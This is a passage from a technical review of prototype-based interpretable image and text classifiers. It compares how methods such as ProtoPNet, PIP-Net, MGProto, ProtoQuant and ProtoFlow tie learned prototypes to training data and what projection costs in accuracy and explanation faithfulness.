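Tang and colleagues claim that doctors can check the model's reasoning. Their evidence is a set of worked examples, which don't measure how often a doctor would catch an error. They also warn that attackers might be able to reconstruct training recordings from the model. Projection adds a more direct privacy problem, because its explanations are meant to show a real patient's recording.

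### The ProtoSSL study with medical students

Song and colleagues asked people to judge their prototypes. Their method first learns a bank of 1,000 prototypes from heart recordings without using diagnoses. It trains the backbone and prototypes so that different recordings from the same patient produce similar patterns of prototype scores.

For a new dataset, the method assigns each diagnosis the 14 prototypes whose scores best separate recordings with that diagnosis from recordings without it. It then projects each prototype onto the most similar one-second window from a training recording with the prototype's diagnosis, and fits a simple classifier to the scores.

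The comparison model learned its prototypes directly from the diagnoses in the target dataset, PTB-XL, as ProtoPNet models usually do, and also projected them. It was more accurate than the ProtoSSL version in the study, with an average AUC of 0.900 across 71 diagnostic labels, compared with 0.881.

In the blinded study, seven final-year medical students trained in reading heart recordings assessed 20 test cases covering four diagnoses. Both models had classified every case correctly. For each model, the students judged whether the prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the test recording.

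| Share of favourable ratings | ProtoSSL | More accurate comparison model | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25.0 points (14.3 to 35.7) |
| Match is convincing | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15.0 points (5.0 to 25.0) |

If every student rated all 20 cases, each model received 140 ratings per question, and the first row corresponds to 128 and 93 favourable ratings. Song and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0156 for both differences, the lowest their test can produce with seven participants. That value requires all seven to favour the same model, so every student favoured ProtoSSL on both questions. However, seven students and four diagnoses are a narrow basis for conclusions about doctors in general.

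The study gives good evidence that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better examples. Song and colleagues suggest that training on diagnoses selects patterns that help classification but that people don't always see as typical. That may be right, but the difference could also come from the data, since only ProtoSSL had first trained on a large separate collection of heart recordings. Song and colleagues had another model that learned from the same collection with labels, and including it in the student study would have helped separate the two explanations.

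The ratings also show that projection alone doesn't make a prototype a good example. The comparison model's prototypes were real recordings with the right diagnosis, but the students rejected about a third of them.

The study can't show whether projection helped the students, because both models projected their prototypes. Adding an unprojected version of either model would not have changed the answers about good examples if its explanations had shown the nearest training window with the right diagnosis, since the students would have seen the same pictures. A test of projection would need to ask about the link between picture and calculation, for instance by having students predict the model's scores from the pictures before and after projection. Song and colleagues note that they measured whether explanations were acceptable, not whether they were useful in the clinic, and that they left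 out cases that a model got wrong. A doctor would most need an explanation in those cases, to reveal the mistake.

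## The case for leaving prototypes as learned vectors

Some researchers skip projection because a network can show a training patch next to a prototype without copying the patch into the prototype. They keep the learned vector and show the nearest training example as an illustration. This avoids the changed predictions that replacing the vector after training can cause.

Chen and colleagues, who support projection, say that the cluster cost in the training loss ensures that projection moves prototypes only a little. Critics of projection argue that if so, copying the nearest patch into the network adds little. If projection moves prototypes further, it may reduce the network's accuracy, but the nearest patch is also a poor picture of the learned vector. The critics' argument therefore depends on how close the learned prototypes are to training images.

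### ProtoSolo

Peng, He and Hu (2025), in *One Prototype Is Enough*, argue for skipping projection and measure how close the prototypes are. Their network, ProtoSolo, gives each species ten prototypes but counts only the best match, so an explanation needs one comparison per species. One photograph of a Laysan albatross scored 4.99 against the closest prototype of its own species and 1.92 against the closest western gull prototype. The last layer turned these scores into logits of 15.89 and 5.11.

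ProtoSolo also changes what a prototype represents. The backbone outputs a stack of grids, one for each feature it has learned to detect. A latent patch takes one cell from every grid and describes one place in the photograph. A ProtoSolo prototype corresponds to one whole grid, called a feature map, which records how strongly a single feature appears at each place in the photograph (49 numbers for a 7 by 7 grid). Peng and colleagues made this change because a single local patch gives the network little information when only one prototype counts toward the decision.

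Peng and colleagues first train the backbone and the prototypes, then train the last layer without projecting the prototypes in between. To illustrate a prototype, they search the training images for the feature map closest to it and show the region that the map highlights. Projection would replace the prototype with that map, a sharp change to the network that they blame for lost accuracy.

To check that prototypes stay close to real images without it, they trained both ProtoPNet and ProtoSolo without projection and compared each prototype with its nearest match in the training set:

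| Network and dataset | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | 0.93 | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.95 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| ProtoSolo, birds | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the prototypes of both networks remain closely tied to training images. The figures support this for ProtoSolo but much less clearly for ProtoPNet.

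### What a distance of 1.36 means

Peng and colleagues don't convert these distances into similarity scores, but ProtoPNet's formula makes the conversion easy. They also don't say whether their Euclidean distance is squared, so the table gives both readings, with ε at 0.0001:

| Reported distance | Score if the distance is plain | Score if it is already squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 (ProtoPNet, birds) | 0.43 | 0.55 |
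| 1.16 (ProtoPNet, cars) | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 (ProtoSolo) | 8.52 | 4.61 |
| 0 (identical) | 9.21 | 9.21 |

The term more likely refers to the plain distance, because that is its usual meaning and Peng and colleagues use the plain distance to choose their pictures. Either way, the illustration of a typical ProtoPNet bird prototype scores about 0.5 against that prototype, while an identical patch would score 9.21.

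For comparison, Chen and colleagues show a red-bellied woodpecker whose head scores 6.499 and whose wing scores 4.392 against prototypes of its own species. In another example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 1.447, still well above 0.43, against a head prototype from the wrong species, Brewer's sparrow.

This comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues' scores come from different networks with projected prototypes, and one network can spread its patches more widely than another. In Peng and colleagues' ProtoPNet, new photographs may score low against every species, and the network can still classify them correctly if they score slightly higher against the right one. The distance of 1.36 also summarizes many prototypes. Some may be much closer to a real patch, and these would raise the average score above 0.43 because the formula is steep near zero.

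The cosine similarity of 0.93 overstates how well the prototype matches its nearest patch. ProtoPNet's backbone ends in a function that maps every number to between 0 and 1, and vectors with only positive entries point in broadly the same direction. Two unrelated vectors with entries spread evenly over that range have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Pearson correlation corrects for this by subtracting each vector's average first, so unrelated vectors score about 0. ProtoPNet's Pearson correlation is 0.75, which means that the prototype and its nearest patch share about 56% of their variation.

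The nearest patch is still much closer to the prototype than a random one would be. Two unrelated vectors of 512 such numbers would be about 9.2 apart, nearly seven times the distance of 1.36 between the patch and the prototype. The patch and the prototype are clearly related, but they aren't interchangeable in the network.

The gap matters most when a reader compares the new photograph with the displayed training patch. If a patch of the photograph and the training patch are each 1.36 from the prototype, they could be in the same place, or on opposite sides of the prototype and 2.72 apart. If they lie at right angles as seen from the prototype, they are 1.92 apart. The network's formula would give that pair a score of 0.24, although the explanation would show 0.43.

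For ProtoSolo this error is small, so the picture represents the vector almost exactly. The albatross's score of 4.99 corresponds to a distance of about 0.08 from the prototype. If the displayed feature map is 0.01 from that prototype, comparing the photograph directly with the map would give a score between about 4.8 and 5.2.

However, projection also does little harm when prototypes are this close to real images. ProtoSolo's accuracy on birds was only 0.1 points lower with it. Skipping projection can protect accuracy most when prototypes would otherwise have to move far, as in ProtoPNet, but the nearest patch is then also the least accurate picture of the prototype. ProtoSolo is therefore good evidence that pictures of unprojected prototypes can be accurate, but it gives little evidence that such prototypes need to be left unprojected.

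### How often the pictures show the bird

Peng and colleagues also tested whether ProtoSolo's pictures fall on the bird or on the background. For each prototype they measured what share of the displayed box lies on the bird. (One passage describes the measure as the share of the bird that the box covers, but they call it precision, which fits the first definition.) They then counted the prototypes above several thresholds:

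| Share of the box on the bird | Projected prototypes | Unprojected prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 84% | 89% |
| Above 30% | 71% | 80% |
| Above 50% | 61% | 70% |

Unprojected prototypes do better at every threshold, but the reason is unclear. Projection doesn't change which picture a prototype gets, so leaving the vector in place probably doesn't improve the pictures. The nine-point gap at the 50% threshold probably comes from differences between the two trained networks.

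The measure also doesn't test whether an explanation is faithful. If a network recognises gulls by the sea behind them, a faithful picture would show the sea and score badly, while a misleading box on the gull would score well. The figures do show that skipping projection didn't cause ProtoSolo's pictures to shift to the background.

### PIP-Net

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net* (2023), avoid the choice by storing no prototype vectors. Each of the backbone's features, or channels, is itself a prototype. The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

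1. The backbone produces a grid of 26 by 26 cells, with 768 channels in each cell.
2. Within each cell, the network converts the 768 values into shares that add up to 1. Training pushes most of the total onto a single channel.
3. For each channel, the network keeps the highest share found anywhere in the photograph. This is the prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1.
4. The last layer multiplies the presence scores by weights that are never negative and adds up the results for each species.

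Nauta and colleagues show what a prototype represents by displaying the ten training patches that activate its channel most strongly. The prototype's score comes directly from that channel, so there is no separate prototype vector for projection to replace.

PIP-Net can still be described in terms of distances. Reading the fifth channel gives the same number as taking the dot product of the cell's values with a vector that has 1 in fifth place and 0 elsewhere. That vector acts as a fixed prototype, and training brings the patches to it. If a patch has a share of 0.99 in the fifth channel, its other shares add up to 0.01, so it lies less than 0.02 from the fixed vector. The pictures can therefore be very close to the prototype without projection.

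Closeness alone wouldn't make the ten patches look alike to a person. Nauta and colleagues give the example of clip-art pictures in which children are happy if either the sun or a dog is present. A network trained only to tell happy children from sad ones can place suns and dogs close together and represent both with one prototype. The nearest training patch might show only a sun, so a person looking at it wouldn't learn that the prototype also represents dogs.

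PIP-Net counters this with a training stage that uses no class labels. The network sees two altered versions of the same photograph and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. For the shares z′ and z″ of two matching patches, the loss is

−log(z′ · z″)

averaged over all cells. It reaches zero only if both versions put their whole share on the same channel. If both have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on the same two channels, the product is 0.82 and the loss is about 0.2. The network could also reach zero by giving every patch to one prototype, so a second term penalises prototypes that never appear in a batch of images. Nauta and colleagues keep both terms when they later add the species labels.

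They then measured how often a prototype's ten patches contain the same labelled body part. On training photographs of birds, the average was 92% for PIP-Net and 44% for ProtoPNet. Part of that lead comes from PIP-Net's newer backbone, since it reached only 63% with an older one of the type used for ProtoPNet. The remaining 19-point difference suggests that a network can have more consistent prototypes without projecting them, but PIP-Net's training differs from ProtoPNet's in too many ways to show that skipping projection helped.

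The ten strongest patches could also be unusually clear examples. Nauta and colleagues addressed this on another dataset, PartImageNet, by checking every patch where a relevant prototype had a presence score above 0.5. On average, 92% of a prototype's patches overlapped the same object part.

Projection doesn't solve the separate problem of finding the right region to display. PIP-Net enlarges its grid of scores in the same way as ProtoPNet. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) points out that this method assumes the backbone has preserved the position of each feature. If it hasn't, the box can highlight the wrong part of a correctly chosen photograph.

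### ProtoTEx and prototypes for text

The same choice arises with language models. In *ProtoTEx*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) built a network that detects propaganda in sentences from news articles. It represents each sentence as an array of numbers and measures its distance from 20 learned prototypes of the same form. One prototype stands for all sentences without propaganda, because these have little else in common.

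Unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoTEx keeps R₁, the term in Li and colleagues' digit model that holds each prototype close to a training example. Das and colleagues alternate between moving the prototypes towards training sentences and adjusting the language model to move sentences towards the prototypes. The prototypes remain learned vectors, and the explanation shows the training sentences nearest to the prototypes that most influenced the decision.

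ProtoTEx was as accurate as the language model it was built on, with both reaching 0.75 on macro-F1, a measure that weights the two classes equally. But an early version showed that nearest examples can represent the learned vectors badly. Das and colleagues retrieved the five nearest training sentences for each of the 20 prototypes, and the 100 results included only 17 different sentences. A reader would have seen the same few sentences repeatedly, even though the network used 20 separate prototypes. After they rescaled the distances during training, the number of different sentences rose to 88.

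They also tested whether the examples help people predict the model's decision. Participants saw a new sentence with five training sentences, each the nearest to one of the five most influential prototypes. The participants predicted the decision correctly in 50% of cases, compared with 43.3% when the five training sentences were random.

This small lead seems to come from people answering more often rather than more accurately. Participants said they couldn't make a prediction in 23.3% of cases with random sentences, but in only 8% with ProtoTEx's nearest examples. When they did answer, they were right about 54% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random sentences.

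In a second task, participants judged whether the sentence itself contained propaganda. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. Seeing the model's prediction and examples together raised this to 84% when the model was always right and lowered it to 26% when it was always wrong. Participants thus tended to follow the model even when it was wrong, despite seeing the examples.

### The objection to nearest examples, and the reply

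Many researchers still prefer to project. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), for example, keeps a strict projection step to turn abstract vectors into "visually verifiable exemplars". The main objection to leaving prototypes as learned vectors is that the nearest example is a label attached after training, so it can differ from the prototype in the feature that determines the classification.

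Suppose one number in a prototype records a striped crown, which separates two sparrow species. Training patch A matches the prototype in every number except this one, where it differs by 0.5. Patch B has the right value for the crown but differs by 0.1 in each of 50 numbers that hardly affect the decision. A is 0.5 from the prototype and B is about 0.71 away, so the nearest-example rule shows A, a bird with the wrong crown. A cosine similarity or distance for the whole vector can't reveal this, because it doesn't show which numbers differ. Projection would also choose A, but the network would then use A's crown value in its calculation, so the error would show up in its predictions.

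Supporters of learned vectors can reply that readers could be shown several examples instead of one. A reader who saw both A and B would at least see that their crowns differ, and so have reason not to rely on that feature. In the clip-art example, showing several neighbours would reveal that the prototype covers both suns and dogs. Projection would hide this by moving the prototype onto a sun or a dog, and would make the network worse at recognising the other.

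Showing each neighbour's distance from the prototype helps a reader judge how well the pictures represent it. Distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 suggest that the pictures represent it well, while distances of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5 suggest that none of them does. But a reader still can't work out from these distances which features differ. Locating a vector of 512 numbers exactly would generally require its distances to 513 different patches, which is too many for a reader to inspect.

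*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests ProtoConcepts, which uses ball-shaped prototypes, and provides some evidence for showing several patches. When ProtoPNet recognised a male ruby-throated hummingbird, its single picture suggested that the red throat was decisive. The patches from the ProtoConcepts version suggested that the broader pattern of the grey head and the way it meets the white breast mattered.

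Ma and colleagues also showed online workers the explanations for a network's two most likely species and asked which one it had predicted. Workers were right in 62.1% of cases with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for guessing. This supports the reply only indirectly, because the two groups saw explanations from different networks and because patches inside a ball count equally in ProtoConcepts' calculation, which isn't true of the neighbours of an ordinary vector.

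Another experiment by Ma and colleagues weakens the claim that training always brings prototypes close to real images. They trained a network with 202 prototypes and varied the starting size of the balls. With the smallest size, only about 61 balls contained any training patches. The network was 85.4% accurate with all its prototypes, but only 81.5% accurate after they removed the prototypes with empty balls and refitted the last layer. The removed prototypes had therefore contributed to correct predictions, although no training patch was close enough to illustrate them. With slightly larger balls, about 188 contained patches and removing the rest did not reduce accuracy, but larger balls also include patches that are less alike.

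## The case for tying prototypes to data during training

Ma and colleagues' empty balls show that a prototype can help classify birds while lying far from every training patch. Some researchers blame training for this. In ProtoPNet, the classification loss can pull prototypes away from real patches, and projection moves them back only after the rest of the network has adapted to their old positions. These researchers want training to keep prototypes near the data, so that projection would have little to correct.

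Depending on which of these methods is used, a finished prototype equals a training patch, only lies close to training patches, or can be turned into an image.

### MGProto

In *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the damage done by projection to large gaps between learned prototypes and their nearest training patches. Their model, MGProto, treats each prototype as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, so latent patches are most likely to lie near the prototype. Each bird species has ten of these distributions, which together form a mixture that measures how well a photograph fits the species.

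All the clouds have the same fixed width, chosen so that the density at the centre is exactly 1. The similarity score of a patch at distance d from the prototype then simplifies to

similarity = exp(−π d²)

As in ProtoPNet, only the best-matching patch counts for each prototype. A species' total is the weighted average of its ten scores. The species' probability is this total divided by the sum of all species' totals.

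This score has a very different shape from ProtoPNet's:

| Squared distance d² | MGProto score | ProtoPNet score (ε = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

MGProto's score is almost flat near the prototype, where ProtoPNet's is steepest. Moving a prototype a short distance therefore barely changes MGProto's score for a close match, which could explain part of its tolerance for projection. The comparison is rough because patches may be spread over different distances in the two networks.

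Training alternates between the backbone and the prototypes:

1. Train the backbone on a batch of photographs while the prototypes stay fixed.
2. From each photograph, store the ten patches that best match its species' ten prototypes. For birds, the store holds 800 patches per species, enough for the last 80 photographs.
3. With the backbone fixed, calculate what share of each stored patch belongs to each prototype. A prototype's share is its weight times its score, divided by the sum of the same products for all ten prototypes.
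4. Move each prototype towards the average of the stored patches, weighted by these shares, and update the prototype's weight. Repeat steps 3 and 4 three times.

Steps 3 and 4 adapt expectation–maximisation, a standard algorithm for fitting mixture models. The classification loss updates only the backbone, so it can't directly move a prototype away from the data.

Suppose that patches are single numbers. A species has stored patches at 0, 0.2 and 1, and two equally weighted prototypes at 0.1 and 0.9. The patch at 0.2 scores 0.97 against the first prototype and 0.21 against the second, so 82% of it is assigned to the first. The first prototype is also assigned 92.5% of the patch at 0 and 7.5% of the patch at 1. Each prototype then moves to the weighted average of the patches, which is 0.13 for the first and 0.81 for the second.

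Wang and colleagues mean this averaging when they say that the optimisation "naturally projects" prototypes. Each average is taken over real patches, with the closest weighted most heavily. But neither 0.13 nor 0.81 is a stored patch, so this isn't projection in ProtoPNet's sense. The second prototype's distance from its nearest patch even grew, from 0.1 to 0.19.

In a space with many dimensions, the average of a set of patches can be far from all of them, because each patch can differ from the average in a different direction. Prototypes therefore end up near real patches only if the backbone also gathers the patches tightly around them. Step 1 encourages this, because moving patches closer to their own species' prototypes raises the probability of the correct species.

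Wang and colleagues also found that exact weighted averages left a species' prototypes too similar. They added a penalty for prototypes that lie close together and used gradient descent to find the new positions. This raised the average distance between a species' prototypes from 0.06 to 0.15, and accuracy on birds from 81.2% to 82.2%. The prototypes are still close. If 0.15 is the plain distance, a patch that exactly matches one prototype would score 0.93 against another 0.15 away. An explanation might then show ten different pictures with nearly equal scores.

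Wang and colleagues still replace each prototype with the best-matching patch from a training image of its class. The finished prototype therefore equals a training patch, so the identity argument for projection applies to it. They claim only that their training makes the replacement harmless. Their direct evidence is an accuracy curve for one backbone, ResNet-34, on bird images, where accuracy does not drop when the prototypes are replaced.

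MGProto does well against ordinary networks on full photographs of birds and on Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds:

| Backbone | Birds: ordinary network | Birds: MGProto | Dogs: ordinary network | Dogs: MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 80.6% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 82.2% | 81.1% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2% | 82.8% | 85.2% | 87.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 86.1% |

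Part of the gain comes from two extra loss terms rather than from fitting prototypes to patches. With the classification loss alone, the ResNet-34 version reached 79.6% on birds, and the two terms added another 2.6 points. One improves the backbone's general features, and the other trains the network to recognise a bird from its less obvious parts too. Adding the second term to an ordinary ProtoPNet raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 76.5%, so it also helps without a Gaussian mixture.

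The mixture also lets MGProto reject unfamiliar images, because a photograph that fits no species gets a low total for every species. With the threshold set to accept 95% of bird photographs, MGProto trained on birds wrongly accepted 0.05% of car photographs and 7.6% of pet photographs, compared with 1.1% and 8.1% for PIP-Net.

However, the Gaussians work as a measure of closeness, not as a realistic model of where patches fall. MGProto's vectors have 64 numbers, and a random draw from one of its Gaussians would typically land about 3.2 from the centre, where the score is practically zero. Real patches lie much closer. In one worked example, a Le Conte's sparrow has a total of 2.429 over 200 species, which is possible only if some prototype lies within about 1.2 of one of its patches.

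The method also has practical drawbacks. The averages are unreliable if the store is too small, and a store that is too large contains patches computed by an outdated version of the backbone. In a few classes, nearly all stored patches were assigned to a single prototype until Wang and colleagues balanced the assignments. They also warn that MGProto would be hard to use on ImageNet's 1,000 classes because it needs separate prototypes for every class and a final search through every training image.

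### ProtoQuant

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) makes its main claim on ImageNet. The method starts with a trained image classifier, freezes its backbone and replaces only the part that turns latent patches into class scores. The prototypes form a codebook, a list of vectors shared by all classes. As a rule of thumb, the codebook starts with ten times as many vectors as there are classes.

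The first stage of training uses no labels. For each latent patch, it finds the code at the smallest angle to it and moves that code to reduce the squared distance between the two. As in k-means, a code settles near the average of the patches assigned to it. The second stage keeps the codebook fixed and uses labels to learn non-negative weights for how strongly each code counts towards each class.

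Janusz and colleagues describe this as projecting every feature vector onto its nearest concept. ProtoQuant matches a patch to a prototype, which is the reverse of ProtoPNet's projection. It never sets a code equal to a patch, and people see what a code represents by looking at the training patches nearest to it.

Janusz and colleagues call their prototypes grounded and PIP-Net's ungrounded, but by ProtoPNet's standard their codes are unprojected prototypes. The codes are tied more closely to the data than ProtoPNet's learned vectors, because the first stage moves them only towards patches. However, a code that is never the best match for any patch stays where it started.

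The finished classifier doesn't fully replace patches with codes either. It turns a patch's similarities to the codes into shares and keeps the highest share for each code, as PIP-Net does for its channels. With 2,000 codes, a patch with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one code and 0 to all the others would give that code a share of about 80%. (This assumes that the network divides similarities by its temperature setting of 0.1. The published formula multiplies by it, which would make all the shares almost equal and contradicts the description of the setting.)

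Janusz and colleagues also tested the stricter version, which replaces each patch with its nearest code before the original last layer. For a ConvNeXt-Tiny network that scored 88.4% on birds, accuracy fell to 84.6% with 500 codes but only to 87.9% with 64,000. The new last layer reached 86.0% with 500 codes and 87.7% with 64,000. Replacing patches with codes therefore loses information, but a larger codebook recovers most of it.

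ProtoQuant stays close to the original classifiers:

| Dataset and backbone | Original classifier | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Large | 84.14% | 82.87% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.85% | 77.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 80.70% | 80.13% |
| Birds, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4% | 87.6% |
| Birds, DeiT-Small | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Cars, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 92.4% | 92.6% |

The ViT-B/16 baseline was retrained to average its patches, and the standard version reached 81.07%. The best ImageNet result, 82.87%, is 1.27 points below its baseline, which is good evidence that a classifier with prototypes can handle 1,000 classes without losing much accuracy. But ProtoQuant needs a strong classifier to start with. In the bird experiments, the original last layer could already classify the species, so the network must have learned them before the freeze.

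The main drawback is that the explanations are long. One bird model with 3,000 codes reached 87.8% accuracy, but this fell to 82.8% when each species could use only its 30 most important codes, and to 67.2% with ten. Retraining the codes after the cut to ten raised accuracy to 86.1%. However, retraining lets the classification loss move the codes again, which the first stage was designed to prevent.

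Janusz and colleagues also claim that their prototypes are unusually stable. They used a benchmark that alters pixels outside a prototype's highlighted region and measures how much the prototype's score falls. If the region shows what the prototype responds to, the score should barely change.

| Model | Drop in prototype score | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 8.2 |
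| TesNet | 3.4% | 5.8 |
| ProtoQuant, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8% | 1.7 |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 2.6 |
| InfoDisent | 0.11% | 16.5 |
| ProtoQuant, DeiT-Small | 0.07% | 0.35 |

ProtoQuant's accuracy holds up best, but the claim that it makes prototype scores more stable by several orders of magnitude is too strong. InfoDisent, another prototype model on a transformer backbone, is almost as stable by that measure, and the older TesNet is more stable than ProtoQuant's ConvNeXt version. ProtoQuant's two versions differ almost a hundredfold in stability, which suggests the backbone matters a great deal. The test also doesn't show how closely codes resemble training patches, because a code far from every patch could still have a stable score.

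### Prototypes as averages of patches

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) calculate prototypes directly from latent patches instead of learning them by gradient descent. They rely on DINO and DINOv2, transformer backbones that learn from unlabelled images and tend to give similar vectors to similar object parts.

The prototypes take one pass through the training photographs:

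1. Run a batch of photographs through the frozen backbone and discard patches that show background.
2. Assign each remaining patch to one of its species' five prototypes so that the patches match their prototypes as well as possible overall. Each prototype must receive about the same number of patches.
3. Move each prototype 1% of the way towards the average of its patches, then continue with the next batch.

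The assignment rules in step 2 stop one prototype from taking all the patches. Without them, accuracy on birds was only 9.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full method. Keeping background patches reduced accuracy to 64.3%. However, a bird's wing covers many more patches than its beak, so giving each prototype an equal number of patches may split the wing between prototypes or combine small parts in one.

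The rule does produce varied explanations. For each species, Zhu and colleagues drew a box around the area where each prototype matched best, then scored how little the boxes overlapped, with 100% meaning no overlap. With five prototypes per species on a DINOv2 backbone, their method scored 94.5% and ProtoPNet scored 12.0%, so ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly pointed to the same place.

After this first stage, each prototype is a running average of patches, and the model classifies 78.0% of bird photographs correctly. Zhu and colleagues then freeze the prototypes, add a trainable block to the backbone and train for five more epochs, which raises accuracy to 91.0%.

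The second stage weakens the link to the data. The backbone produces different vectors for the same photographs, but the prototypes remain averages of the old vectors. An extra loss term pulls each patch towards its assigned prototype, so the two probably stay close, but a finished prototype is neither a training patch nor an exact average of the patches that the finished network produces. Zhu and colleagues use the nearest training patches only to illustrate the prototype.

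In the main comparison on birds, the method reached 90.8% accuracy with the larger DINOv2 backbone, compared with 90.7% for TesNet, the best alternative, and 88.5% for ProtoPNet. With the older DINO backbone, it led the best alternative by more, 86.9% to 84.5%. These baselines are all prototype models, so the comparison doesn't measure how the method's accuracy differs from that of an ordinary classifier on the same backbone. The method also needs a backbone that already groups object parts well, because the first stage can't correct one that doesn't.

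### Models that can draw a prototype

If a generative model can turn any prototype into a picture, the prototype doesn't need to equal a training patch. Li and colleagues' autoencoder worked this way. ProtoVAE (2022) does too, but it uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each image a distribution of possible codes instead of a single one.

Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues object in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024) that an autoencoder can only approximately reverse its encoding. The decoder may add or remove details, so its picture may not show exactly what the prototype represents. Their model, ProtoFlow, uses a normalizing flow, a network made of steps that can each be undone exactly. It turns an image into a code when run forwards and any code into an image when run backwards.

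To be reversible, the network can't discard information, so the code needs at least as many numbers as the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Each class has several Gaussian distributions in this space, and each distribution is a prototype for a whole image, not for a part. The density that the model assigns to an image is

p(image | class) = p(code | class) × |det J|

Here J describes how the network stretches or compresses the space around the image. Since |det J| is the same for every class, it cancels when the model compares them. If the classes are equally common, the model chooses the one whose prototypes give the code the highest density.

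A ProtoFlow prototype doesn't equal a training image, but the model can draw its centre without approximation. The picture may still be misleading, as Carmichael and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten broad classes such as birds and cars. They trained one version with an extra loss term that rewards the same prediction for two altered copies of an image, and one without it:

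| Training | Picture of the centre | Random samples from the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| With the extra term | Fairly clear | Noise |
| Without the extra term | Blurred | Realistic images of the class |

The training images also lay closer to the centres in the second version, although its centres looked worse. A clear picture of the centre can therefore be a poor guide to what the prototype covers, partly because there are so many dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random draw from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 lands about 55 from the centre, so almost no draws land near the point in the picture. With the extra term, Carmichael and colleagues could get presentable samples only by restricting the draws.

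Recognisable pictures come mainly from simple images and broad classes. On CIFAR-10, some of ProtoFlow's centres resemble a bird or a car, though Carmichael and colleagues themselves call these images "bird/car-adjacent". The available pretrained flows also limit ProtoFlow to images of 64 by 64 pixels, about a twelfth as many pixels as in a 224 by 224 photograph.

For accuracy, the closest baselines are flow models that classify without prototypes:

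| Dataset | ProtoFlow | Best flow model without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.36% | 99.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.54% | 91.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.80% | 66.22% |

On CIFAR-10, Carmichael and colleagues also list published results of 84.9% for ProtoPNet and 84.6% for ProtoVAE. ProtoFlow is less accurate when classes differ in small details. It reached only 59.8% on a collection of 102 flower types and 53.6% on breeds of cats and dogs. ProtoQuant, with a ResNet-50 backbone, reached 95.4% on the same flower collection. The comparison is unequal because image sizes and pretraining differed, but more than 35 points is a lot of accuracy to give up for being able to draw the prototypes.

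Carmichael and colleagues also tried fitting the Gaussians with expectation–maximisation, as MGProto does, but gradient descent gave better accuracy. ProtoFlow's classification loss therefore moves the prototypes directly, as ProtoPNet's does. A high density under a prototype doesn't guarantee that an image looks like the training data. In one test on CIFAR-10, images of random noise had a high likelihood under the prototypes.

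## How much accuracy projection costs

MGProto and similar methods try to prevent a loss of accuracy, but researchers disagree about how large that loss is. Wang and colleagues call it drastic. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025), another paper on the network that counts only each species' best match, reports a difference of 0.6 percentage points for ProtoPNet on birds and 3.8 points on cars. Researchers disagree partly because they measure accuracy at different stages of training.

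### Immediate drop, remaining loss and gap

The immediate drop is a trained network's accuracy just before projection minus its accuracy just after. The remaining loss is how much of that drop is left after refitting the last layer. The gap to an ordinary network is the difference in accuracy between the finished prototype model and a standard classifier on the same backbone. Only the immediate drop and the remaining loss measure the effect of projection.

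Some invented figures show how far apart the three can be:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82% |
| Prototype network before projection | 80% |
| Prototype network just after projection | 74% |
| Projected, then refitted | 79% |
| Not projected, but refitted | 81% |

Projection immediately lowers accuracy here by 6 points, from 80% to 74%, and the refit raises it to 79%. The remaining loss from projection is 2 points, measured against a network refitted without projection. Comparing 79% with the original 80% understates this loss because a refit can also help an unprojected network, by replacing the fixed weights of 1 and −0.5 with better ones. The projected and refitted network is 3 points below the ordinary network, but that gap also includes every other effect of classifying with prototypes.

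To isolate the accuracy loss that remains after refitting, a researcher would copy one trained network, project the prototypes in only one copy, refit both and test them on the same photographs. If the two networks were trained separately, the difference in their accuracy would also include the ordinary variation between training runs.

The drop in accuracy can also understate how many predictions projection changes. On the 5,794 test photographs of birds, a loss of 0.6 percentage points means about 35 more errors. Projection could produce that loss by causing 35 new errors and correcting none, or by causing 235 and correcting 200. In the second case, far more photographs would get a different label.

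### The published comparisons

Wang and colleagues followed accuracy during training for ProtoPNet, MGProto and TesNet, a ProtoPNet variant that represents each class with concepts at right angles to one another. Peng and colleagues compared finished networks with and without projection:

| Model and dataset | Backbone | Stage | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, birds | ResNet-50, but see below | After refit | 79.2% | 79.8% |
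| ProtoPNet, cars | ResNet-50, but see below | After refit | 86.1% | 89.9% |
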